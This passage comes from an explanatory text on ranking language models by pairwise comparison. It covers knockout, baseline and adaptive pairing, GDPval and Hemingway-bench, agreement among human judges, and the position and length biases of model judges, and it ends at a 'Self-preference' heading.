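The organiser should also randomise which answer comes first in every comparison, because some judges favour the first answer. If a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 55% of the time, a model that always comes first would gain about 35 Elo points over an equal opponent. Randomising the order nearly cancels this advantage over a few hundred comparisons. Judging each pair in both orders balances the positions exactly and exposes verdicts that change with the order, but doubles the number of comparisons.

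If every comparison includes the same baseline model and shows its answer first, a judge that favors the first answer will make the other models' win rates against the baseline too low. Readers would probably take those figures at face value. The ranking of the other models should mostly stay the same, because they all have the same disadvantage.

### Which answers to compare

Twenty models answering 220 prompts produce 4,400 answers under any pairing scheme, but the number of comparisons depends on the scheme. Comparing every pair of models takes 190 comparisons per prompt, while comparing each model with a separate baseline takes 20.

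*Arena-Lite* (Son, Oh and colleagues, 2024) proposes holding a knockout tournament on every prompt. With 20 models, this takes 19 matches, because every model except the winner loses exactly once. A program shuffles the models into a bracket with 32 places, and a model drawn against an empty place advances without a match. Winners play each other until one model is left. Each prompt gets a new random bracket, and at the end the Bradley–Terry model turns all the verdicts into ratings.

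| Scheme | Comparisons | In both orders | Verdicts per model | Margin of error on a difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate baseline | 4,400 | 8,800 | 220 | ±65 points |
| Knockout on each prompt | 4,180 | 8,360 | 418 on average | ±46 points |
| All pairs | 41,800 | 83,600 | 4,180 | ±15 points |

The last column roughly estimates how precisely each scheme measures the Elo difference between two models, with each pair judged in one order. It assumes that all the models are equally strong and that every verdict is independent. The second assumption overstates precision most for the all-pairs scheme, which uses each answer 19 times, so an answer that happens to be unusually good or bad affects all 19 verdicts.

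Comparing all pairs of models produces a direct result for each pair, so it can reveal a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Its only drawback is that it is expensive. Many of the comparisons are between a very strong model and a very weak one, with a predictable result, and adding a twenty-first model takes another 4,400 comparisons.

**Baseline.** Adding a model takes only 220 comparisons and doesn't change the other models' scores, which makes this the most convenient scheme for a leaderboard that grows one model at a time. The scores are less precise, though, because one of the two answers in every comparison comes from a model that nobody is trying to rank. Each model therefore gets about half as many verdicts as in a knockout with a similar number of comparisons. The baseline also has to be replaced as models improve, as happened with Arena-Hard-Auto. If the baseline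 is one of the 20 models, it isn't compared with itself, and the total falls to 4,180 comparisons, the same as for knockouts.

In a knockout, the best models play the most matches, up to five per prompt, while a model that always loses its first match gets a total of only 220 verdicts. This is useful for choosing a winner but less useful for ranking the bottom half. Every match must also produce a winner. In the published algorithm, the first model advances unless the second model's answer is better, so a tie counts as a win for the first model. An organiser who judges each pair in both orders needs another rule for when the two verdicts disagree.

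A mediocre model reaches the later rounds mainly on prompts it happened to answer well, so its matches there are not a fair sample of its work. Son and colleagues follow the Bradley–Terry model in assuming that results don't depend on the prompt. The earlier evidence that different models win on different prompts makes this doubtful, although the effect on the final ranking may be small.

In **adaptive pairing**, the organiser starts with a rough rating for each model and then mostly compares models whose ratings are close. The information in a verdict is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that the first model wins. This product is 0.25 for two equal models and 0.083 for two models 400 points apart, so a verdict on the equal pair gives about three times as much information. The organiser decides how many comparisons to run and can stop when the margins of error are narrow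 enough.

The scheme gives up most direct comparisons between models that are far apart in the ranking. Their difference must be inferred through a chain of models between them, which works only if the Bradley–Terry model describes the results well. Early mistakes can also send comparisons to the wrong pairs for a while.

Raw win rates are a poor basis for ranking models under knockout or adaptive pairing, because strong models mostly meet other strong models. Even the leader may win only slightly more than half of its comparisons.

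### Does direct comparison beat a baseline?

Son and colleagues claim that knockout tournaments rank models more reliably than comparisons against a baseline, and with fewer comparisons. They argue that a baseline separates two models on a prompt only if its answer falls between theirs in quality. If both models beat the baseline, the verdicts don't show which model was better. They add that preferences may not be consistent enough for results against a baseline to predict which model would win a direct match.

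They first tested the claim in a simulation. They took ratings from Chatbot Arena as the truth, generated match results from them, and checked how well each scheme recovered the original order. Knockouts did better across different numbers of models and prompts and different levels of judge accuracy. But the simulated results follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which preferences are always consistent, so the simulation can't test the second part of their argument. The advantage must come mainly from getting more useful verdicts per model. The formula for the judge's errors is also odd. As printed, it gives two equal models each a 40% chance of beating the other when the judge's accuracy is 0.8, which leaves 20% unexplained.

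The second experiment used real answers from 19 leading models to the 500 Arena-Hard-Auto prompts, with that set's original baseline and several models as judges. Son and colleagues measured the rank correlation between each scheme's ranking and Chatbot Arena's ranking on hard prompts, and reported the median of 500 trials:

| Judge | Prompts | Baseline | Knockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
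| GPT-4o | 250 | 0.963 | 0.960 |
| GPT-4o | 500 | 0.964 | 0.970 |
| GPT-4o mini | 500 | 0.912 | 0.933 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 500 | 0.924 | 0.930 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 500 | 0.820 | 0.850 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 500 | 0.756 | 0.811 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 500 | 0.592 | 0.552 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 500 | 0.089 | −0.124 |

Knockouts usually beat the baseline, but only slightly when the judge was good. With 19 models, the difference between 0.964 and 0.970 equals about three swaps between neighbours in the ranking. At 250 prompts, GPT-4o did slightly better with the baseline. Knockouts helped more with the cheaper judges in the middle of the table. The two smallest judges did better with the baseline, but neither is suitable for this task.

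So the claim holds for most of the judges tested, but "consistently" is too strong. The choice of judge mattered much more than the pairing scheme. The experiment also doesn't show that the tournament itself produced the better results, because it compared knockouts with one rather old baseline and not with the same number of random pairs. Picking a tenth of all pairs at random would also take 4,180 comparisons in the example above, and for equally strong models it would give about the same margin of error as the knockouts. It would be simpler to run, and the judge could make all the comparisons at once instead of waiting for each round to finish.

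Son and colleagues found that comparing a new model with a baseline placed it in a finished ranking more accurately than a binary search did. The binary search compares the new model with one in the middle of the ranking, then with one in the middle of the upper or lower half, and so on. With GPT-4o as judge, this put models 1.72 places from their true rank on average. Using the top model as the baseline on every prompt reduced the error to 1.39 places. An organiser could reasonably use direct comparisons to build a ranking and a strong baseline to place models added later.

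### GDPval-AA as a worked case

Each model attempts each of the 220 public GDPval tasks once. In one task, the model acts as a sound technician for a touring band and has to draw a one-page stage plan as a PDF, with five musicians, their microphones and monitors, and numbered lists of inputs and outputs.

A model that approaches the limit of 250 turns gets a warning. If it fills more than 70% of its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, the harness prompts it to summarise its progress and then clears the earlier messages. To submit, the model must call a "finish" tool and list its files. It can also abandon a task as impossible.

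Artificial Analysis chooses comparisons in two stages. It starts with balanced sampling, which spreads each model's matches across tasks, judges and opponents. Once every model has a rough rating, it switches to adaptive pairing, which matches models with similar ratings while still balancing each model's tasks. Without that balance, most of a model's matches could be on tasks from a few occupations.

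For each match, the program labels the two sets of files "Submission A" and "Submission B" at random and picks one of three judges: GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Claude Opus 5. The judge receives the task, the reference files and both submissions, with documents as both text and images. Matches on tasks with audio or video always go to Gemini 3.8 Flash, which can process them directly, so the ranking on those tasks depends on one judge's preferences.

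The company then fits ratings to all the verdicts and fixes the scale by giving DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at its "max" setting, a rating of 1600. The leaderboard has Claude Opus 5.5 at 1866, Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856, each with a margin of error of about 26 points. A model with a 10-point lead wins about 51% of the time, so these three are effectively tied, and a second run of the tasks could easily change their order.

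In the first version, from January 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro judged every comparison, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. Version 2, in June, replaced this judge with a panel, raised the turn limit from 100 to 250 and set human performance to 1000. In early September, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the sampling and the anchor so that ratings would move less when new models joined. Version 2.1 followed later that month with DeepSeek as the anchor. Claude Fable 5's June rating of 1818 and Opus 5.5's 1866 are therefore on different scales, and the current scale is no longer fixed to human performance.

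In June, GDPval-AA had the largest weight in Artificial Analysis's main index, at 20%. AA-Briefcase joined the index in September, and by version 4.3 it counted for 15% and GDPval-AA for 10%. The company was shifting weight to tests with private tasks, such as AA-Briefcase, to make the index harder to game. In October it dropped GDPval-AA from the index, though it still publishes the ranking separately.

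## People as judges

Artificial Analysis uses models as judges in GDPval-AA. The original GDPval used professionals, and *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average comparison took them over an hour. A visitor to an open arena can vote after skimming two answers. An organiser who wants human judges has to decide how much time they should spend, somewhere between these extremes, and then work out how much to trust their verdicts.

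### Who should judge

Volunteers don't have to be paid, but they decide what to judge and when to stop, and few will choose to compare two tax memos. Volunteers work best when anyone can take in the answers at a glance, as with the pictures in Alibaba's AI Arena.

Paid crowd workers will go through a whole list of pairs in whatever order the organiser chooses. Most of them can tell whether an email is polite or an explanation is clear, but they can judge little more about a contract or a nursing plan than how professional it looks. Paying per verdict rewards speed, so hourly pay is safer when the answers are long.

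Specialists can check the substance of an answer, but they cost more. For everyday chat, the gain may be modest. Chiang and colleagues had graduate students re-judge a sample of Chatbot Arena votes, looking up facts where necessary. The students agreed with the site's visitors between 72% and 83% of the time, and with each other between 79% and 90% of the time. Specialists are much easier to justify when a layperson could not spot a bad answer. For example, a hospital choosing a model to draft discharge letters should have the drafts judged by the doctors who would sign them.

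### What to ask them

Judges who are asked only which answer is better must each decide how much weight to give layout relative to accuracy. The organiser can set priorities, for example that a wrong figure outweighs any amount of polish, and let judges practise on a few pairs first. Separate scores for qualities such as accuracy and style help readers see why a model won, though a judge who likes an answer overall tends to score it higher on every criterion.

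A judge who has no preference and no "tie" button has to choose at random, which adds noise without favouring either model. A tie button removes this noise, but some judges will press it to avoid reading closely. It also gives the organiser a choice of headline figures. Suppose a model wins 40% of its comparisons, ties 20% and loses 40%. Its score is 40% if only wins count, 50% if ties count as half, and 60% if the organiser reports "wins or ties". The model is level with its opponents, so a "wins or ties" score above 50% doesn't show that a model is ahead.

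"Both bad" works better as a separate question than as a voting option, because one unusable answer may still be clearly better than the other. Asking "Would you use this?" about each answer keeps the preference for the ranking and records whether the winner was usable.

### Finding careless judges

The easiest way to check whether judges read the answers is to time them. Two 600-word answers take about five minutes to read at an ordinary 240 words a minute, so a judge who gives a verdict after 20 seconds has skimmed. Slow judges aren't necessarily careful, though, since they may have been doing something else.

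Control pairs are harder to cheat on. The organiser mixes in ten pairs where one answer is plainly worse, perhaps because it addresses a different question. A judge who guesses has about a 5% chance of getting at least eight right, while a careful judge who gets each one right 95% of the time has about a 99% chance. The organiser can also show some pairs again with the sides swapped to catch anyone who always picks the left-hand answer. Written reasons used to be a good check too, but a paid judge can now get a chatbot to write them.

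Judges who guess at random narrow the gaps between models but tend not to reverse their order. If a model would win 70% of comparisons among careful judges and a fifth of the verdicts are random guesses, its win rate falls to 66% and its Elo lead shrinks from 147 points to 115. A lazy judge who follows a rule, such as picking the longer response, does more harm because the rule helps some models and hurts others.

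### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, which is how often two judges given the same pairs reach the same verdict. Two people who guess at random between two options agree half the time, so 50% agreement is no better than chance and 70% is only 20 points above it.

Luck plays a bigger part when one side usually wins. If two judges each choose model A 90% of the time without reading anything, they both choose A in 81% of cases and both choose B in 1%, which makes 82% agreement. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for two judges, corrects for this:

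kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is calculated from how often each judge gives each verdict. Kappa is 1 when judges always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

| Example | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model wins about half the time | 70% | 50% | 0.40 |
| One model wins 90% of the time | 85% | 82% | 0.17 |

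Allowing ties also changes the measured agreement. In their human check of MT-Bench, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues found that people agreed on 81% of the opening questions when only clear preferences counted, and on 63% when a tie was a third option. Random choice would give 50% and 33%. Correcting for chance, as kappa does, gives about 0.62 and 0.45. People evidently draw the line between a slight preference and a tie in different places.

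Kappa can be low even when judges agree on most prompts. If model A is better on nearly every prompt, careful judges will nearly always choose it, so chance agreement will be high and a few mistakes will pull kappa down. An organiser should therefore publish the raw agreement and the share of each verdict alongside kappa. Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic, can handle larger panels and missing verdicts.

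### Mistakes and differences in taste

Suppose two judges agree on 70% of pairs. Perhaps every pair has a better answer and each judge finds it 82% of the time, making mistakes independently:

0.82² + 0.18² ≈ 0.70

A majority vote would then be right about 91% of the time with three judges and about 96% with five.

But perhaps nobody made a mistake. If 82% of people prefer one answer to a given prompt and 18% honestly prefer the other, two people picked at random will also agree 70% of the time. Adding judges will measure that split more precisely but won't remove it. It is better to keep every verdict, because reporting only the majority decision would hide the minority's preference from readers who may share it.

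An organiser can tell random mistakes from differences in taste by giving the same judges the same pairs again a few weeks later. Judges who make random mistakes will contradict themselves about as often as they contradict each other, which is 30% of the time here, while judges who differ in taste will mostly repeat their earlier choices. Real disagreements usually have both causes. The organisers of the 2014 translation contest measured both kinds of consistency and found that judges agreed with themselves more than with one another, though far from perfectly.

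Adding judges doesn't correct a mistake that they all make. If every judge trusts a confident tone, a panel of fifty will be just as wrong as a panel of three, but its margin of error will be narrower.

Even for random mistakes, a second judge on the same pair is often poor value. When the two models are about level and there are no ties, *m* judges who agree with each other at rate *a* are worth

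m / (1 + (m − 1)(2a − 1))

verdicts on separate pairs. With 70% agreement, three judges on one pair tell the organiser as much about the overall win rate as 1.7 verdicts on different prompts. Most organisers should put one judge on most pairs and a second on perhaps a tenth of them. With 2,000 pairs, that gives 200 double verdicts, enough to estimate agreement to within about six percentage points. Larger panels make sense when prompts are scarce and answers are expensive.

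### GDPval

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote GDPval's tasks from their own work. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours. The full set has 30 tasks for each of 44 occupations, and the 220 public tasks include five for each.

Judges from the same occupation as the human expert received the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one of them by the expert. They ranked the work and explained their choices in writing. According to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025), the judges used detailed rubrics. Each of seven models attempted every public task three times, and three judges compared each attempt with the expert's version. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, or about a year of full-time work for one person if each comparison took an hour.

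The expert's work served as the baseline, so the main scores compare each model with people, and the models with each other only indirectly. The judging was also not perfectly blind. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but did not change the text, and they note that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok.

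**Agreement.** Two experts with years in the same job agreed 71% of the time, with half credit given when one chose a tie and the other chose a winner. Two people picking at random among win, tie and loss would score 56%, and two picking at random between win and loss would score 50%. Corrected for chance, the experts' agreement is a kappa of roughly 0.34 to 0.42, which is low for people with that much experience.

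Patwardhan and colleagues considered kappa and similar statistics less suitable because the verdicts are ordered, from loss through tie to win, but versions for ordered verdicts exist and would have been useful. Agreement was highest on the weakest models, which the researchers attributed to those models' work being easier to tell from a human's. Some of that agreement would be expected by chance. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons, and leaving ties aside, two judges choosing it at random at that rate would agree 78% of the time.

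OpenAI also trained an automated grader, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time. This raw figure is close to 71%, but after the same correction for chance, the grader's agreement is only about two-thirds to three-quarters as high. OpenAI still recommends human experts for grading.

In autumn 2025 the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, whose work won or tied 47.6% of the time. In a separate cost analysis, the researchers put GPT-5's win rate at 39.0%, o3's at 35.2% and o4-mini's at 29.1%. They calculated that a professional who tried GPT-5 once, reviewed the result, and redid the job whenever it fell short would spend about 11% less time. The saving is small mainly because reviewing is slow. A judge's first look at a task took 109 minutes on average, over a quarter of the time needed to do the task from scratch.

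Other experts then reviewed the comparisons GPT-5 had lost. They rated about half of its losing work as acceptable but weaker than the human's, and 29% as bad or worse, including 3% that would have been catastrophic in real use. In the remaining 23% of ratings, they thought the model should have won, which fits the 71% agreement well. A win rate alone doesn't distinguish acceptable work that lost to better work from work that failed.

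Scores have since risen a great deal. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) lists win-or-tie rates of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Whether these can be compared with older figures depends on whether ties are included and whether people or an automated grader did the judging. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmarks, lists win rates and wins plus ties separately.

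At 85%, the human baseline is becoming less useful, in the same way that Arena-Hard-Auto's old GPT-4 baseline did. In July, the results table in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) listed GDPval-AA instead of OpenAI's own test, GDPval. OpenAI published no GDPval score for GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026).

The scores may predict what people do at work, but the evidence is weak. In December, OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) linked larger gains on GDPval to faster growth in business use of its strongest models. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) gives the correlation between GPT-5.6's gains and growth in use as 0.34 across 19 departments. With so few departments, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.69. It includes zero, so the positive correlation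 could be due to chance.

### Hemingway-bench

GDPval's tasks can usually be judged partly on correctness. This is much less true of a bedtime story, so the choice of judges matters even more. Surge AI recruited professional screenwriters, poets, speechwriters and copyeditors as judges for Hemingway-bench, its fixed-prompt arena for writing. Surge sells human evaluation, so it has a commercial interest in showing that expert judges notice what crowds and automated graders miss.

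The prompts include ordinary requests, such as an email to a landlord, and harder ones, such as a piece in the style of 1950s Beat poetry. The judges compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them and rate the overall quality of each. They also rate eight separate qualities, including creativity, coherence, truthfulness, humour and whether the answer reflects what the request implied. Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 took the top three places in the first ranking, which used more than 5,000 comparisons.

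By August 2026, Surge AI's *Hemingway-bench* leaderboard had 35 models. These are its top nine, together with Claude Opus 4.5 and the model in last place:

| Model | Place | Rating | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 1118 | 1097–1139 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 2 | 1075 | 1053–1097 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 1069 | 1053–1085 |
| Kimi K3 | 4 (tie) | 1066 | 1044–1088 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4 (tie) | 1066 | 1048–1084 |
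| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 1061 | 1040–1082 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7 | 1055 | 1032–1079 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 1054 | 1030–1078 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9 | 1053 | 1038–1068 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 1015 | 995–1035 |
| Nova 2 Pro | 35 | 754 | 724–784 |

If the ratings follow the usual Elo scale, professional writers would prefer Claude Fable 5's text to the runner-up's in about 56% of comparisons, a real but modest lead. Only 22 points separate second place from ninth, so the order within that group means very little. Anyone choosing between those models for a particular kind of writing would learn more from reading a few dozen samples than from their ranking.

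Surge's judges explain their choices, citing both mistakes in the responses and their own taste. One prompt asked for a horror-comedy story of under 500 words about someone whose life turns out to be a television stunt. The judge noted that the losing story ran slightly over the limit, which anyone can check by counting, and also called it boring. Another writer might have disagreed that it was boring, and adding more judges would not prove either of them wrong.

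Surge AI contrasts its method with Arena, arguing that Arena's users often spend only a few seconds on a comparison and so reward confident, polished prose. This is plausible, but Surge gives no timings to support it. Surge also reports that EQ-Bench, a writing leaderboard with a model judge, agreed with expert writers as little as 43% of the time. It does not report how often two of its own writers agree with each other, and the model judge would look much worse if that figure were 90% than if it were 60%.

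### What human judges reward

Worries that polish sways judges go back to the first chatbot arenas. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had models write answers in more and less assertive tones, and found that crowd workers noticed fewer factual errors in the assertive ones. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) put flaws into answers and found that judges rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Current models rarely make grammatical mistakes, so that penalty hardly matters now, but length and tone still differ a lot between models.

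Professionals also respond to presentation. In GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1 stood out for appearance, such as slide layout, and GPT-5 for accuracy, including following instructions and calculating correctly. Claude came out ahead overall. But The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that on plain text, where layout matters little, Claude won 14% of comparisons with the human experts and GPT-5 won 22%. On PowerPoint files, Claude won 48%. The tasks differed by format, so layout may not explain the whole gap. Still, judges told to ignore appearance might well have put GPT-5 first.

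Patwardhan and colleagues also tried to improve GPT-5's presentation by telling it to convert its documents to images, inspect them, and fix anything cut off, overlapping or unreadable. Black squares, which had appeared in more than half of its PDFs, disappeared, and the share of PowerPoint files with glaring formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points, but better formatting may not explain the whole gain, because the new instructions also told the model to check its facts and avoid padding. Judges can reasonably mark down a report full of black squares, since a client who received it would have a legitimate complaint.

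Expert judges can also object to too much style. One of Surge's prompts asked for a text message ending a relationship. Amazon's Nova 2 Pro wrote a letter with headings and a numbered list of the partner's failings, and lost to a few plain paragraphs from GPT-5.2 Chat. For a short speech thanking school staff, the judge also preferred GPT-5.2 Chat's version to Kimi K2's, which likened two gift cards to oxygen. Surge picked these examples to make its point, so they show that some experts resist ornament, but not how often.

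An organiser can measure the effect of formatting by stripping the headings, bold type and bullet points from a few hundred pairs of answers and giving them to a fresh group of similar judges. If a model wins 60% of the original comparisons and 52% of the plain ones, formatting accounts for about eight points of its win rate. Whether to count those points depends on the use, since formatting is part of the job of making slide decks but has no value in answers that a phone assistant reads aloud.

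## Language models as judges

GDPval's experts took over an hour to compare two pieces of work. A language model needs minutes at most and costs far less, so an organiser can have it judge the answers to every prompt and rerun the arena whenever a new model appears. The judge is usually an ordinary chat model following written instructions. Fatigue doesn't affect it, but its verdict may change when the two answers swap places, and it may favour text that resembles its own.

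### A judging prompt

A judging prompt is a template that a program fills in for each comparison. This invented example has the same parts as most real ones:

> Two answers to the same question appear below. Decide which one would better serve the person who asked. Weigh accuracy first, then relevance, completeness and clarity. Ignore the order of the answers, their length and their labels.
>
> **Question:** *(the prompt)*
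>
> **Answer A:** *(one model's answer)*
>
> **Answer B:** *(the other model's answer)*
>
> Compare the answers in a few sentences. Then write a last line containing only A, B or TIE.

**The question and answers.** The judge needs everything the models had, including files and earlier messages. Zheng and colleagues first gave GPT-4 each part of MT-Bench's two-part questions in a separate prompt, but it struggled to find the earlier reply that a follow-up referred to. Showing both conversations whole in one prompt largely solved this. Even neutral labels can affect the judge's choice. An early Claude model favoured the first answer in 75% of pairs, but in only 11% after the researchers renamed the two assistants, so it had mostly been favouring the name "Assistant A".

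MT-Bench's prompt lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as criteria, but does not specify how to weigh them. It also instructs the judge not to let length influence its decision, although depth and detail both tend to make an answer longer.

A judge model's explanation can affect its verdict only if the explanation comes first, because the model writes one token at a time and each token depends on the text before it. The judging prompt for Arena-Hard-Auto, as *JudgeBench* (2024) describes it, also has the judge write its own answer to the question before comparing the two submissions. This helps only if the judge can solve the task.

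**Output format.** The judge must give its verdict in a strict format so that a program can find it. Some prompts ask for one of five grades, from "A is much better" to "B is much better". In *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that asking the judge only to name a winner usually gave a ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's, especially with weaker judges. When Llama-3.1-70B judged answers to the Arena-Hard prompts, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena was 0.93 for naming a winner and 0.84 for five grades.

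### MT-Bench and agreement with people

MT-Bench provided the first detailed evidence that a model could stand in for human judges. Its questions cover eight categories, including writing, roleplay, mathematics and coding. Six models answered them, from LLaMA-13B up to GPT-4. GPT-4 compared every pair of models, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on a random selection of the comparisons. When both judges had a clear preference on the opening questions, GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time, compared with 81% for two people.

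The 85% agreement rate covers only about two-thirds of the votes. It leaves out those where someone called a tie or GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers swapped places. If all of those are counted as ties, GPT-4 agreed with a person 66% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 63% of the time. By either measure, GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other.

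GPT-4's 85% agreement with individual people doesn't make it a better judge than they are. If opinion splits in the same proportion on every pair and two random people agree 81% of the time, a judge that always picked the majority's favourite would agree with a random person about 89% of the time. GPT-4's rate is halfway between those two figures.

Agreement also depends on the gap between the models, rising from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for the most unequal pairs. A contest between LLaMA-13B and GPT-4 is easy to judge, but the models at the top of a current leaderboard are much more closely matched.

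When people disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its explanation. The participants found the explanation reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. It may have included points they had missed, or it may just have been persuasive.

Zheng and colleagues also identified four weaknesses: position bias, a preference for long answers, a possible preference for the judge's own answers, and poor grading of mathematics. Later studies have measured the first three on newer models and identified another weakness, inconsistency between repeated runs.

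### Position bias

To measure position bias, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, so that the two answers would be similar in quality. Three models then judged each pair in both orders, with instructions to ignore the order. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times on 65% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46% and Claude-v1 on 24%.

Nobody has fully explained the bias. Zheng and colleagues suspected the training data or the way these models process text from left to right. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) found a more specific clue in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*. They had four judges compare summaries of 200 Guardian science articles, placing the article either before or after the two summaries. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1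 picked whichever summary came first in both orders on 52% of pairs, and whichever came second on 1%. With the article last, those figures were 7% and 26%.

The researchers think judges choose by position when they can't tell which summary is better. The evidence is indirect, since the pairs whose verdicts flipped were barely more alike in wording than the rest.

Two numbers describe a judge's position bias. The *flip rate* is the share of pairs on which the winner changes when the answers are swapped. The *net bias* is how far the win share of the answer shown first is from 50% when the judge sees every pair in both orders. A judge can do well on one and badly on the other. When the article came last, GPT-OSS-120b flipped on 24% of pairs, but its flips favoured the first summary almost as often as the second, so its net bias was only half a percentage point.

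In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) measured net bias for 21 judges on MT-Bench. It ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, and small, cheap models generally did worst. The median flip rate, available for 16 of the judges, was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively correct. Zarei and colleagues found much higher flip rates, from 24% to 53%, when the judge had to pick a winner between summaries of equal length.

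Even the direction of the bias varies between studies. GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026). In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used news summaries, it chose whichever answer came second in both orders 273 times, and whichever came first only 27 times. GPT-5.4 was the only one of eight judges without a clear order preference in *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot answers, yet it had the fourth-largest net bias among Norman and colleagues' 21 judges. Because a published figure may not apply to a new arena, an organiser has to test a judge on the actual prompt and material.

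#### Swapping the order

The standard remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and count a win only if both verdicts agree. Suppose models X and Y answer 100 prompts. X wins 55 in both orders, Y wins 25 in both orders, and the verdict flips on the other 20. Counting flips as ties gives X

55 + 20/2 = 65 points out of 100, or 65%.

If all 20 flips favoured whichever answer came first, other procedures would give quite different results:

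| Procedure | X's score | X's Elo lead |
|---|---|---|
| Both orders, flips count as ties | 65% | 108 |
| Both orders, flips left out | 69% | 137 |
| One order, X always first | 75% | 191 |
| One order, X always second | 55% | 35 |

Leaving out the flips exaggerates X's lead by removing the prompts on which the models were hardest to separate.

Judging each pair once, with the sides assigned at random, also gives 65% on average and needs half as many verdicts. With 200 verdicts, judging 100 prompts in both orders measures X's score to within about 8.3 percentage points, while judging 200 similar prompts once each measures it to within about 6.6. New prompts are therefore the better use of verdicts if they are available and the models' answers are cheap to generate. If there are only 100 prompts, adding the second order narrows the margin from about 9.3 points to 8.3. A reasonable compromise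 is to randomise the sides for every pair and judge perhaps a fifth of the pairs in both orders to track the flip rate.

Swapping the order of the answers balances out position bias but doesn't make the judge better at telling answers apart. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) investigates whether a judge's activations during the first verdict can predict that the verdict will flip when the order is swapped. This could make many second calls unnecessary, but it requires access to the model's internals. Zheng and colleagues raised GPT-4's consistency from 65% to 77.5% by adding three worked examples to the prompt, at four times the cost.

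Zarei and colleagues found that allowing judges to answer "equal" made verdicts depend on the order of the responses more often in six of eight settings, partly because judges chose a winner in one order and "equal" in the other. The best results came from having the judge write an analysis for each criterion first and then allowing "equal". This reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65% compared with judging each criterion without either change.

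The judges also became much less decisive. They called the summaries equal in both orders on 51% to 67% of comparisons and consistently picked a winner on only 9% to 29%. A judge that always answered "equal" would be perfectly consistent but useless for comparing models, so an organiser should report how often the judge finds a winner along with the flip rate.

### Preference for length

A preference for length is harder to treat as a bias because a longer answer may be better, for instance if it includes another example or a necessary warning. People also tend to rate longer summaries more highly, and chat models learn partly from human preferences, so model judges may have learned this preference from human ratings.

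The simplest measure is how often the longer answer wins. In Zarei and colleagues' study, the longer summary won 74% of decided pairs, although winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. When the researchers held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length, the average gap fell to one word, but the longer summary still won 57% of the time.

Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between difference in length and verdict on MT-Bench. It was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, compared with about 0.25 for the uncontrolled summaries. Both studies included GPT-4o-mini. The material differed, but values this close to zero are still surprising, because even an unbiased judge should show some correlation if better models write fuller answers. Norman and colleagues warn against concluding that the bias has gone. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), three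 of four judges still favoured longer responses.

A padding test checks whether a judge prefers a longer answer that adds no information. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and added a reworded copy of the list to each. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. An organiser can run the same test on a new judge in an afternoon.

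The most direct remedy is to give every model the same target length, but models often miss it. Only 7% of GLM-4.5-Air's first drafts came within 10% of the target, compared with 60% of GPT-OSS-120b's. Zarei and colleagues had a program count the words and send each draft back until it met the length requirement. This suits summaries, where length is part of the assignment. In a general arena it would hide a real difference between models, since choosing a suitable length is part of writing a good answer. The alternative is to correct for length statistically when computing the ranking.

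### Self-preference

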